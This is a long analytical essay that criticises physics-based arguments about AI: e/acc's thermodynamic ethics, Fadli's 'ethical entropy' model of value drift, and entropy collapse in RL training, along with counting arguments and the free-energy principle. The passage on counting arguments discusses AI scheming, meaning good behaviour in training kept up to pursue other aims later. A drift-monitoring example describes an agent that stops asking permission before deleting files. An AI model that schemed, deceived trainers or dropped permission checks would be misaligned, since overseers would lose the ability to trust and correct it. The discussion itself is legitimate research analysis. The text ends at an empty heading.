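David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals suddenly shift from describing what is the case to saying what ought to be, without explaining the step. Verdon makes this move openly. He told Hsu that e/acc is a framework, built up from physics, for describing what is good and moral. In the earlier interview with Lex Fridman, he said that according to the laws of physics, the future will statistically be "better and grander".

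A comment under the notes gives a counterexample. A doctor could treat a patient's cancer but declines, saying it is the will of the universe that she die and return her nutrients to the soil, and explains the nitrogen cycle at length. The science may all be correct, but it is no reason to let her die. Similarly, high infant mortality was normal for thousands of years, but few parents took that as a reason to let their children die.

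If growth is inevitable, nobody needs to promote it. Verdon sometimes talks as if it is, as when he told Hsu that the future he described is "just where things are gonna go no matter what". But he also said that people who dwell on disaster make it more likely, and that a world government might succeed in stifling progress. These statements are consistent if the bias towards growth is real but people can resist it. In that case they have a choice, and the bias does not settle whether they should resist it.

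Older writers who based an ethics on the same physics gave nearly opposite advice. In 1912 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed an "energetic imperative" to waste no energy and put it to use. In 1959 the American physicist R. B. Lindsay argued that since entropy always rises in the end, people have a duty to resist it by creating as much order as they can. The early points of the e/acc notes instead celebrate faster dissipation. All three accept the second law but differ about what is worth having, which thermodynamics cannot settle.

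Natural selection gives Verdon a better reply than inevitability does. He told Hsu that people, companies and cultures that embrace growth will gain resources and spread, while those that don't will fade out. His slogan for this is "accelerate or die". On this view, nobody has to derive an "ought" from physics. Values that favour growth will be the ones that survive, and anyone who wants a place in the future had better adopt them.

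As advice, this argument has a sound form. If someone wants their ideas or descendants to last, and acceleration is the best way to achieve that, they have a reason to accelerate. But the reason depends on what they want to preserve. Hsu put to Verdon the case of someone who doesn't want human beings to disappear, and for whom no improvement would make up for that. Verdon described a trade-off in which people who stay as they are become less and less fit and die out, while those who change fast lose their connection with what they were. He expected some people to merge with machines, and expected other machines to have no tie to humans at all. By his own account, then, acceleration may not preserve what this person cares about, and his prediction that their values will lose does not show that those values are mistaken.

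Verdon tries to close this gap by calling pleasure and pain noisy estimates of an organism's chances of survival. He concludes that people should aim directly for persistence instead of happiness. But even if he is right about where these feelings came from, survival may explain why someone has a final goal without being that goal. People evolved a taste for sweet things because sugar carries energy, yet someone eating a peach may want the taste and not the calories. Couples who use contraception have desires that evolved because they led to reproduction, but they aren't trying to conceive.

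The appeal to the neutrality of physics about biology has the same weakness. The laws of thermodynamics apply equally to minds that run on neurons, minds that run on silicon, and things with no mind at all, such as a forest fire, which dissipates energy very well. If this neutrality were a reason to stop caring about humans in particular, it would be an equally good reason to stop caring about intelligence.

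### What survives of the argument

One modest conclusion does hold up without dissipative adaptation or the will of the universe: acquiring free energy is a common instrumental goal, even though hardly any agent would want it for its own sake. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources, including free energy. Every computation and every physical action uses some free energy. An AI needs electricity whether its goal is to prove theorems, cure malaria or fill the world with paperclips. Energy in reserve also gives it more options later.

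The value premise here is weak, but it does require that the AI want something and that having more energy help it enough to be worth the effort of getting it. An AI whose only goal is to prove one theorem might need a few days of electricity and have no use for a star. How much energy a machine will seek depends on its goal, how close it is to achieving that goal, and what it would have to give up to get the energy.

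The AI has a use for free energy but not for entropy. Acting dissipates energy, so an agent with plans for the distant future has a reason to limit dissipation and store energy rather than burn it early. Living things already do this to some extent. Merlo and Barandiaran point out that organisms concentrate and store energy for later use, and that people design houses to hold heat in. They are replying to the ecological psychologist Rod Swenson, who proposed that nature always takes the available paths that produce entropy fastest. His example was a warm house, which loses heat faster through an open window than through its walls. But the warmth of the house does not open the window. The principle does not explain why some paths are available and others are not, which is usually what needs explaining in biology.

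The claim that selection favours capturing energy is separate, and it is empirical. It holds only if the members of a population differ in how much energy they capture, pass those differences on, and leave more copies when they capture more. Verdon and Bayeslord appeal to a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they state as "average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness". Strictly, only the heritable part of the variance counts, and fitness means success in leaving descendants. Capturing more energy sometimes brings that success, but so can frugality, as with the microbes beneath the sea floor that have survived on almost nothing for an extremely long time. England's earlier work on self-replication, which Perunov and colleagues summarise, gives a minimum amount of heat that an organism must release to copy itself. It does not show that releasing more heat is an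 advantage. If two bacteria divide equally fast, the one that wastes less energy needs less food.

AI systems may partly meet the conditions for selection. Developers build new models from old ones, drop the ones that fail, and copy each other's successes. But developers also pay for electricity, so if two models are equally good they have a reason to keep the one that uses less, even while the industry's total consumption grows. Verdon wants many competing AIs, partly because he thinks a single dominant one would be dangerous. His argument from selection also needs competition, because an AI or a civilisation with no rivals left could stop growing without anything replacing it.

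## The argument that AI drifts from its goals by a second law

Verdon and Bayeslord use the second law to predict more intelligence. Other writers use it to warn that the good behaviour of an AI system might decay unless someone maintains it, as tidy rooms and well-kept machines do. Fadli (2025), a computer scientist at Capitol Technology University in the United States, gives the most explicit version of this warning in *The Second Law of Intelligence*. Fadli defines a quantity called ethical entropy and argues that it rises in any AI that nobody keeps correcting.

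Developers train a neural network by showing it small random batches of data. After each batch, they nudge its weights (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it) in the direction that most reduces its error. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. Because the batches are random, the weights follow a partly random path. Fadli holds that misaligned settings of the weights vastly outnumber aligned ones, so this path will tend to lead to misaligned ones. Flawed rewards make this worse, because a network can learn to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Fadli concludes that the network's goals will spread out unless somebody keeps doing "alignment work", such as further training on human feedback. Fadli calls the analogy with thermodynamics "not merely metaphorical".

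### The formula and the simulation

Suppose that an agent might be pursuing any of n goals, and that an observer can infer from its behaviour a probability p(gᵢ) for each. Its ethical entropy is

S = −Σ p(gᵢ) ln p(gᵢ),

which is the Shannon entropy of the distribution over goals, in nats. Fadli describes it as a measure of divergence from the intended goals, and takes it to change at the rate

dS/dt = σ − γ,

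where σ is the rate at which noise and flawed rewards produce entropy and γ is the rate of alignment work. The central theorem is that S never falls when γ is zero. Stability requires γ to exceed a threshold,

γ_crit = (λ_max / 2) ln N.

N is the number of weights, and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in the weights. For 7 billion weights and a λ_max of 1.2, the threshold is 0.6 × 22.67, or 13.6 nats.

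Fadli reports a simulation of a model of that size. Without alignment work, the model's ethical entropy rose from 0.32 nats to an average of 1.69 (standard deviation 1.08) over 10,000 steps. With γ set to 20.4, one and a half times the threshold, the entropy settled at 0.00. Comparing twenty runs of each kind gave a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The simulation solves Fadli's own equation numerically, with figures such as the 7 billion weights typed in, and does not run a language model. The tiny p-value therefore shows only that the equation gives different answers for different values of γ. Fadli also ran the simulation with noise alone, which raised the entropy from 0.32 to 1.12 nats, and with flawed rewards alone, which raised it to 0.89. With both causes, it rose to 1.69. That rise of 1.37 equals the sum of the separate rises, 0.80 and 0.57, so the two effects add, whereas Fadli suggests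 that they reinforce each other.

The threshold is also hard to reconcile with the equation. If S changes at the rate σ − γ, the work needed to hold it steady is σ. Fadli estimates the part of σ that comes from noise as (η²/2) λ_max tr(Σ), where η is the learning rate (the size of the nudges) and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the noise. That estimate shrinks with the square of the learning rate and reaches zero in a finished network, whose weights no longer change. The threshold doesn't include the learning rate, so it would still be 13.6 nats for the finished network.

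### Ethical entropy in real language models

The following month brought an attempt at measurement. Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, replaces the unspecified goals with five categories of behaviour:

- helpful and aligned answers
- helpful but misaligned answers, which try to help but go against the user's values or constraints
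- justified refusals of harmful requests
- unjustified refusals of harmless requests
- irrelevant or nonsensical answers

Three annotators labelled 1,500 responses, and Fadli used the labels to train a small language model to classify responses, which reached 94.2 per cent accuracy on validation data. Fadli then took 100 prompts, half from a test of truthfulness and half from a set of harmful requests, and drew 100 responses to each prompt from models in the Llama, GPT, Claude and Gemini families. The "base" models averaged 0.70 nats and the tuned models 0.12. Fadli reports that over 1,000 simulated interactions the base models drifted upwards by about 0.013 nats per step, while the tuned models hardly moved.

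The gap between 0.70 and 0.12 is plausible, but it can be explained without a law of drift. A base model has learned to continue text rather than answer questions, so its replies are bound to vary more. Only the Llama comparison used a publicly released base model and its tuned version. Anthropic and Google don't offer their base models, so Fadli substituted older or less safety-trained models, such as Gemini 1.0 Pro for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and acknowledges that these comparisons show only relative differences.

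The drift rates fit the other figures badly. Entropy over five categories cannot exceed ln 5 = 1.61 nats, but a rise of 0.013 nats per step would add 13 nats over 1,000 steps. At that rate, entropy would rise from zero to the final value of 0.70 in only 54 steps. In a case study of a chatbot, entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 nats over 500 interactions, or about 0.0007 nats per interaction, roughly one-eighteenth of the 0.013 rate.

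Fadli calculates "effective alignment work" by subtracting a tuned model's drift from the base model's. The tuned models barely drift, so the result is always about 0.013, which is roughly the base model's drift. A tuned model's weights don't change while it answers test questions, so if its entropy stays low during the test, that is evidence against the claim that keeping entropy low takes continuous work. The theorem also can't explain drift during the test, because the noise it describes comes from changes to the weights.

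### Spread is not divergence

Shannon entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which outcomes have them. Swapping the labels "helpful and aligned" and "helpful but misaligned" throughout the data would leave every entropy score unchanged.

| Invented model | Ethical entropy (nats) | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always helpful and aligned | 0 | 0% |
| Always helpful but misaligned | 0 | 100% |
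| Half aligned help, half justified refusals | 0.693 | 0% |
| 90% aligned help, 10% misaligned help | 0.325 | 10% |
| 10% aligned help, 90% misaligned help | 0.325 | 90% |

A model that always does harm gets a perfect score of zero. Fadli says that zero means perfect alignment only "if that goal is the intended one", but the equations omit this condition, and so does the maximum of 0.2 nats that Fadli proposes as a standard for regulators. A reliably harmful model would be well under that limit.

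The harmless model in the third row scores 0.69, almost the same as the base models' 0.70. On a question about mixing two medicines, a cautious answer and a polite refusal might both be acceptable, but a model that gave each half the time would look thoroughly misaligned. Fadli avoids a worse problem by calculating the entropy separately for each prompt. Pooling the prompts would also give a score of 0.69 to a perfect model that answered all the ordinary questions and refused all the harmful requests.

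The last two rows are the ones that matter for drift. If a model slid from 90 per cent good answers to 10 per cent, its entropy would rise from 0.325 nats to 0.693 halfway, then fall back to 0.325, so the monitor would show an improvement during the second half of the decline.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence already measures divergence from the intended goal, with the intended distribution as the source and the AI's actual distribution as the model. If developers intend a single goal g*, the divergence is −ln q(g*), where q(g*) is the probability that the AI pursues it. It is 0.11 nats when that probability is 90 per cent and 2.30 nats when it is 10 per cent, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Fadli's description fits this quantity, but the formula gives the spread. The argument equivocates, because the reason to worry about rising ethical entropy depends on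 its being divergence, while the theorem is about spread.

Another problem is that the entropy over n goals cannot exceed ln n nats. The first paper's starting value of 0.32 matches a 90/10 split between two goals, but two goals allow at most 0.69. An average of 1.69 needs at least six goals, and a run one standard deviation higher needs at least sixteen. The paper does not specify n, and its equation, dS/dt = σ − γ, does not cap the entropy at ln n. The choice of categories also affects the estimates. When Fadli used three categories instead of five, the estimates fell by 0.15 to 0.22 nats for the same models.

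### What noise does to a network's goals

A better measure would not fix the theorem, because its proof assumes that random noise in training raises S on average. A toy network with two goals, A and B, shows that this assumption can fail. A single weight, z, sets the odds between the goals. They are equally likely at z = 0, and each increase of 1 in z multiplies the odds of A by about 2.7. Training in this example provides no corrective feedback and only nudges z at random, with equal chances of moving it up or down.

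The entropy is at its maximum of 0.69 nats when z = 0, so any change in z from there lowers it. As the random nudges add up, z moves away from zero in one direction or the other, and the network favors one of its goals more and more strongly. By the time z has a standard deviation of 5, noise alone has brought the ethical entropy of half of all such networks below 0.15 nats.

The entropy of the distribution over weights does rise, like that of a spreading gas. If someone trained thousands of these networks, their values of z would spread out along the line, and an onlooker who had not examined a particular network could not tell whether it favoured A or B. But this entropy describes uncertainty about where a network might end up, whereas Fadli's theorem is about how mixed one network's goals are.

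A network in training also differs from a gas in a box because gradient descent pulls its weights towards lower error at every step, whereas nothing pulls the gas molecules back into a corner. A system under such a pull is not isolated, so the second law doesn't stop its entropy from falling.

### Entropy collapse

Training often lowers a language model's policy entropy, which is the Shannon entropy of the model's choice of its next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers watch policy entropy closely when they train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In this kind of training, the model tries many solutions, and training strengthens the ones that earn more reward.

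Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that unless researchers intervene, policy entropy drops sharply early in training, and performance then levels off. They fitted the relation

R = −a e^H + b,

where R is performance, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the setting. The model in effect pays for its gains with entropy, and when H reaches zero the score can rise no further than b − a. They also derived the reason. If an answer that the model already favours earns more than the average reward, the update makes it still more likely, and the distribution sharpens. The opposite can happen when an unlikely answer does well, but in their experiments the sharpening mostly won.

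Researchers call this entropy collapse, and it is hard to prevent. Work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that sampling a model's answers more randomly delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models' confidence matched their accuracy less closely when the collapse was more severe, so low entropy isn't always healthy, even in mathematics. Falling entropy isn't a law either, because entropy can also rise during training. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes "entropy explosion", in which a model's choices become so random that it stops learning.

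A defender of Fadli could reply that reward for correct answers is corrective feedback, so entropy collapse is alignment work succeeding. But then any reward that sharpens a model's behaviour would count as alignment work, including a reward for lying. A fairer test of the theorem would remove the useful feedback and leave the noise. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes close to this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with random rewards. The training algorithm limits, or clips, how far one update can raise or lower the probability of a token. Even with random rewards, the limit on decreases raised entropy and the limit on increases lowered it, so whether entropy rose or fell depended on how the researchers set the limits.

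Policy entropy and ethical entropy are different quantities, but the first limits the second. Fadli's classifier puts each response in exactly one category, so the entropy over categories for a given prompt cannot exceed the entropy over whole responses. If a model always gives the same answer, for example, that answer always falls in the same category. But the limit is often loose, because an average of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer, and five categories allow at most 1.61. Entropy collapse therefore disproves the idea that training generally makes models more erratic, but it doesn't show what happens to their values.

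### Following values through training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied values directly. They saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at intervals during the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They asked these copies 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. On a sample of 100 answers, its judgements agreed with those of two of the researchers 92 per cent of the time.

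Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate example answers. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the shift was almost complete within the first 9 per cent of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, hardly changed neutrality but raised support by 0.15. These shifts matched the datasets, in which about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

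The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. With two popular datasets, this usually changed the model's stances little, because the two answers in a pair tended to take the same stance, though one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues then built 9,453 pairs whose answers took opposite stances. When the supportive answers were marked as better, one common method, DPO, shifted support on immigration by 0.53. Another, PPO, barely changed it, probably because PPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point.

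If Fadli's law governed these models, their answers should have spread more and more evenly over the three stances. Bhatia and colleagues instead saw them move towards whatever stance the training data favoured, by an amount that depended on the algorithm. Fadli's second paper reasonably cites their work as support for monitoring drift, but the work doesn't support the idea that drift has a fixed direction. The study covers only small models and stated opinions, and it ends when training ends, so it doesn't show how an AI agent would behave after months of work.

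### Do bad goals win because there are more of them?

Fadli's premise that misaligned settings fill most of the space also appears in arguments that don't involve entropy. A post from May 2026, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, gives the usual form. Only a tiny fraction of the goals that a superintelligent AI could end up with would let humanity survive, so unless something about training favours that fraction, the AI will probably end up with a goal outside it. Even if this argument were right, it would not vindicate ethical entropy, because an AI that settled on one bad goal and kept it would have an ethical entropy of zero.

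Turning volume into probability requires a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each region of the space gets. Someone who picks a number between 1 and 100 with all values equally likely has about a 9 per cent chance of getting one below 10. If all values of its logarithm are equally likely, the chance is 50 per cent. Goals have no natural scale that settles which measure to use. The argument also requires a process that picks points in proportion to the measure. A marble dropped into a bowl doesn't do this, because it ends up at the lowest point, which takes up almost none of the bowl's surface. For a gas, physics supplies both the measure and the process. Microstates of equal energy get equal weight, and the laws of motion preserve those weights as the gas evolves. Nobody has shown that anything similar holds for gradient descent.

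In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this reasoning to a favourite argument of creationists, who calculate that hardly any possible protein would work and conclude that evolution could never have found one. Natural selection doesn't draw proteins at random, and training doesn't draw networks at random.

The best-known criticism targets a narrower argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, set out the argument that many different goals would lead an AI to scheme, but only a few specific ones would make it behave well sincerely, so training is more likely to produce a schemer. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) answer with a parody that reaches a false conclusion. Far more functions fit a network's training data but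 fail on other data than fit both, so by the same reasoning training should nearly always produce networks that only memorise their examples.

That prediction is badly wrong. In one experiment they discuss, a network was trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, and the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has about 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions are useless on new problems, but the network learned to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found bad networks by rewarding failure on data outside the training set, and many were close to a good network in the space of weights. Ordinary training instead produced a network with 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data.

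Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how someone divides up the possibilities, as with the number and its logarithm. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that the parody should count settings of a network's weights instead of functions, because training chooses settings. A simple function corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one, because it leaves more of the network free to vary. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that networks will generalise. This is a good answer to the parody, but it changes the original argument. Once simple goals count for more, the number of bad goals is not enough to show that a network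 will probably learn one. The conclusion depends on which goals are simple for a network to represent. A later commenter illustrated the point with a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet anyone can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

Another reply under the essay argues that scheming differs from memorising. A network that has only memorised its examples fails when tested on new ones. A capable schemer would give the right answers whatever its real goal was, so the training data could not rule out any of those goals, and the simplest would hardly be human welfare. The objection is sound for an AI that already understands its situation and plans to deceive its trainers. For other AIs, the commenter agrees that counting provides negligible evidence. In one study that critics of counting cite, an AI learned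 to run to the right in a video game because the coin it was meant to collect was always there. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this.

Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the counting argument, in which training seems able to produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone gives a reason to dismiss it. That is reasonable advice for people who know little about what training favours. The success of neural networks at generalising shows that training strongly favours some outcomes over others, but not that it favours benign goals. So Belrose and Pope refute the step from "more numerous" to "more likely", but they do not justify their figure of 0.1 per cent, which would require positive evidence about the goals that training tends to produce.

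### Opposite lessons from the same law

Other writers have drawn very different conclusions about AI from the second law. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025), Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, suggests that entropy may make superintelligence impossible. He compares current investment in it to an imaginary 1925 in which every carmaker is racing to build a car that needs no fuel. Maxwell's demon can't get around the second law however clever it is, and Lawrence hopes to find a similar limit on intelligence, though he says the work is far from that goal. Landauer's principle doesn't currently provide one, because the minimum energy it sets for erasing information is far too small to limit in practice how intelligent computers can become.

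*The successor of entropy reduction from consciousness*, by contrast, describes intelligence as driven by a "physics-grounded imperative to reduce entropy", and its author expects AI to follow the same imperative. *The Nature of Intelligence* (2023) defines intelligence as the processes that lower entropy by using energy. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) reaches a similar view. It starts with the order inside living bodies, then expresses an organism's internal entropy as the Shannon entropy of its model of the world. But these are different quantities, since an animal can keep its body in good order while being very unsure about the weather.

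Writers have used the second law to argue that AI will scatter its goals, that superintelligence will never arrive, and that AI will tidy up the world, while Verdon and Bayeslord expect AI to speed up dissipation. The second law is compatible with all of these futures, as long as total entropy rises. Each author predicts a particular future by adding a claim about training, computation or what minds want, and the evidence has to bear on that claim.

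### Spread as a warning sign

*Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) also holds that AI systems tend towards disorder, but presents this as an engineering principle rather than a physical law because outside controls can suppress it. Ethical entropy likewise makes more sense as an engineering measure, which may or may not be useful.

The entropy gauge could be useful because nobody has to decide in advance which behaviours are bad. Suppose a company's AI agent has always asked permission before deleting files, and one week it asks only seven times in ten. The entropy of that choice rises from 0 to 0.61 nats, which gives an engineer a reason to investigate. The gauge would miss an agent that switched overnight from always asking to never asking, because its entropy would be zero before and after. To catch that, the engineer also needs to record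 how often each behaviour occurs and compare those frequencies with last month's and with what the company intended.

People who train reasoning models have also found that policy entropy alone is an unreliable guide to performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) calls overall entropy "an ambiguous diagnostic". In its experiments, one method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the resulting models still solved 61 or 71 per cent of a standard set of mathematics problems, depending on their size. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises reading entropy together with performance on held-out problems.

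The threshold for Fadli's alarm is also too low. The alarm draws 50 responses to each new prompt and goes off if their entropy differs from the value for the previous prompt by more than 0.001 nats. If all 50 responses to one prompt fall in one category and a single response to the next prompt falls in another, the entropy changes by about 0.1 nats, a hundred times the threshold. The alarm would sound almost constantly, even for improvements, because it ignores the sign of the change.

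Engineers can test whether a given AI drifts without assuming a rate or a direction. They would give the system the same prompts at regular intervals, keep the sampling settings fixed, and record any changes to its weights, instructions or stored memory. If harmful answers became more common, this record would help them trace the cause, which might be new training data, a flawed reward or a long conversation that changed the system's behavior, and each of these would need a different remedy.

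## The free-energy principle and the agent in a dark room

Fadli expects the behaviour of an uncorrected AI to become less and less predictable. A better-known theory suggests almost the reverse. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist whose views Verdon linked with his own, holds that everything living things do, from seeing to eating to evolving, serves to lower a single quantity. He calls it free energy and treats it as a stand-in for surprise. If he is right about everything that lasts, someone could argue about machines as follows:

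- Anything that keeps itself going acts to minimise surprise.
- An advanced AI agent will keep itself going.
- So it will want a world with as few surprises in it as possible.

People are a rich source of surprises, so this conclusion would matter to them.

In *The lure of free energy*, Schwarz quotes Friston's claim that any self-organising system at equilibrium with its environment must minimise its free energy, and complains that Friston isn't very good at explaining the theory. But the central quantity takes only a few lines to derive.

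### Free energy as a bound on surprisal

A mouse in a hedge hears a rustle. In the mouse's model, the cause is either a cat (probability 0.2) or the wind (0.8). A cat makes a rustle with probability 0.9, and the wind with probability 0.1. The probability of hearing a rustle is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the rustle's surprisal is −ln 0.26, or 1.35 nats.

Getting that number meant adding up every possible cause. That is easy with two causes and hopeless with the number that a brain or a robot faces, so statisticians work with a substitute. Write o for the observation, s for its hidden cause, p(o, s) for the probability that the model gives to the two together, and q(s) for the mouse's current belief about the cause. The variational free energy is

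F = Σ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)].

Since p(o, s) equals p(s|o) p(o), this is the same as

F = −ln p(o) + D(q(s), p(s|o)).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the mouse believes after hearing the rustle and what it should believe by Bayes's rule. A divergence is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprisal. If the mouse still thinks a cat is 20 per cent likely, F is 1.86 nats. If it raises that figure to 69 per cent, as Bayes's rule requires, F falls to 1.35 nats and equals the surprisal.

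In Friston's account, perception lowers free energy by improving the mouse's belief, but no belief about the rustle can bring F below 1.35 nats. F can fall further only if the mouse hears something else, perhaps by moving to a quieter hedge, or if its model changes through learning or evolution. Friston's distinctive addition to the statistics is that action lowers free energy too.

### The other free energy

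The name comes from a third way of writing the formula, as an average minus an entropy:

F = Σ q(s) [−ln p(o, s)] − H(q).

Thermodynamic free energy, U − TS, is also an average (of energy) minus an entropy (multiplied by temperature).

| | Thermodynamic free energy | Variational free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | joules | nats |
| What takes the place of energy | the physical energy of each microstate | −ln p(o, s), the improbability of each cause together with the observation |
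| Distribution with the lowest value | the equilibrium distribution, proportional to exp(−E/kT) | the belief that Bayes's rule gives |
| What it is a property of | a body at a given temperature | an observation, a belief and a model |

Variational and thermodynamic free energy have the same mathematical form, and the same techniques work on both, but they describe different things. A charged battery has plenty of thermodynamic free energy but no beliefs. If a programmer edits a simulated mouse's model of the world to make cats twice as common, the mouse's variational free energy changes, while the computer's thermodynamic free energy stays practically the same. A claim that the two coincide in some kind of hardware would need a bridge principle connecting them.

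### Scoring the future

Variational free energy applies to an observation that has already arrived. To choose what to do next, an agent has to score observations that it hasn't made yet. In active inference, the theory of action that Friston and others built on the principle, it scores each policy, or sequence of actions, by its expected free energy. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, give a formula for each future step, which in outline is

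G = risk + ambiguity − novelty.

The risk term makes the agent seek its goals. It is the divergence D(q, p*) between q, the distribution of states the agent predicts under the policy, and p*, its prior preferences, which give high probability to the states it wants. The other two terms make the agent seek information. Ambiguity is how unsure the agent would still be about its state after its observations, and novelty is how much it expects to learn about how the world works.

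Suppose the mouse's preferences assign probability 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. If it stays in its hole, it expects to be fed with probability 0.1, and the risk is 1.76 nats. If it goes out, the probability is 0.5 and the risk is 0.51 nats. Suppose it would also gain 0.3 nats of information about where food is by going out. Assuming the mouse can always tell whether it has eaten, G for going out falls to 0.21 nats, so it goes out.

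### The dark room

Nothing in a dark, silent room would surprise an agent. If animals minimised surprise, as the free-energy principle claims, they would find such a room and stay there until they starved. They don't, so either the principle is false or it uses "surprise" in an unusual sense.

Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed the problem in a 2012 paper written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton argues that if agents can adopt whatever interpretation suits them, the theory is empty, because they reduce surprise by definition. For example, a man who turns up for a football match and finds the players running round the edge of the pitch can end his surprise by deciding that it is an athletics meeting. If agents have no interpretation and simply count how often each sensation occurs, Thornton argues, the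 theory is wrong, because it implies that they should head for the nearest dark room, and real agents don't.

Friston replies that surprise is relative to the creature's own model, which evolution and experience have shaped. He distinguishes the entropy of the sensations, H(s), from the average surprise given a model, H(s|m). In a permanently dark room H(s) is zero whoever is inside, but H(s|m), which is a cross-entropy, depends on the occupant. A cave animal that expects darkness with probability 0.9 has a surprise of −ln 0.9, or 0.1 nats, at each dark moment. A creature that expects darkness with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats, and can lower it by leaving. Friston grants that this is somewhat circular, because dark-room agents can exist only if some creatures can survive in dark rooms. He says that the tautology is deliberate and compares it to natural selection. Clark likes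 the framework but worries that it rules out too little, because it is compatible with a very wide range of lifestyles and kinds of mind.

Friston's reply has a gap, because a creature that learns can come to expect darkness. Suppose the second creature has lived through 100 moments, one of them dark, and learns by counting. After another 900 moments in the room, it has seen darkness 901 times in 1,000, so it now expects darkness with probability 0.9, and its surprise at darkness is only 0.1 nats. Friston's reply works only if the probability stays at 0.01 whatever the creature observes, but then it is hardly a forecast, since it ignores evidence.

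Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) makes a related objection. Hunger will not drive a surprise minimiser out of the room, because hunger in a room without food is entirely predictable. And if a thirsty man predicts that he will drink but isn't drinking, he can remove the mismatch by drinking or, more easily, by ceasing to predict that he will drink. People who are fasting or on hunger strike do seem to revise predictions such as "I drink when I'm thirsty", which counts against the reply that some of these predictions are impossible to revise.

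Sun and Firestone also compare the theory to B. F. Skinner's behaviourism. Skinner said that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky answered that this was either false or trivially true, since the same explanation could be given for any behaviour. Sun and Firestone argue that if people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger in them, then they dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and no behaviour could count against the theory.

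Two groups replied in the same year. *Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, says that an agent's model has to be optimistic. A starving animal goes on predicting adequate glucose, and this prediction drives it to look for food. How firmly a prediction resists evidence depends on its precision, which is roughly the confidence behind it. In a hunger striker, ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than bodily ones. The paper adds that the theory is highly testable once someone has specified the creature's body, surroundings and initial expectations, because everything else must then follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This commits the theory to definite predictions, but the initial expectations then have to provide most of the explanation.

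Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, appeal instead to expected free energy. An agent that wants to avoid error over the long run has a reason to go out and learn, even if learning is surprising at first. They present the information-seeking terms as a natural product of the mathematics. Yet in another 2020 paper, *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, three of the four researchers concluded that exploration does not follow directly from minimising free energy into the future, and that the most natural way to extend free energy to future outcomes discourages exploration. Torresan and colleagues also describe expected free energy as something that theorists put into the agent's prior over policies. Curiosity is therefore an extra assumption, though it may be a good one to make about animals.

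In a rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add a drip and a thermostat to the dark room to keep the body exactly as it should be. Few people would want to stay in this "Homeostatic Room" either. Sun and Firestone also argue that nobody can tell which predictions are optimistic without already knowing what each person wants, since an ascetic may hope for a day of solitary meditation and someone else for a feast. Pessimistic predictions are a bigger problem for the theory. A man who predicts that he will drink too much tonight may ask his friends to stop him. But if predictions work by making themselves true, he should drink more, and the friends he has warned should help him do it.

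I think the logic of this last objection holds only against versions of the theory in which a single state, prediction, serves as both belief and desire.

The formula for expected free energy separates what an agent predicts, q, from what it prefers, p*. If a man expects to drink too much but prefers not to, his q gives drinking too much a high probability and his p* gives it a low one, so he asks for help. This separation avoids treating predictions as preferences, but it brings desires back into the theory in the form of p*.

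### Three things called surprise

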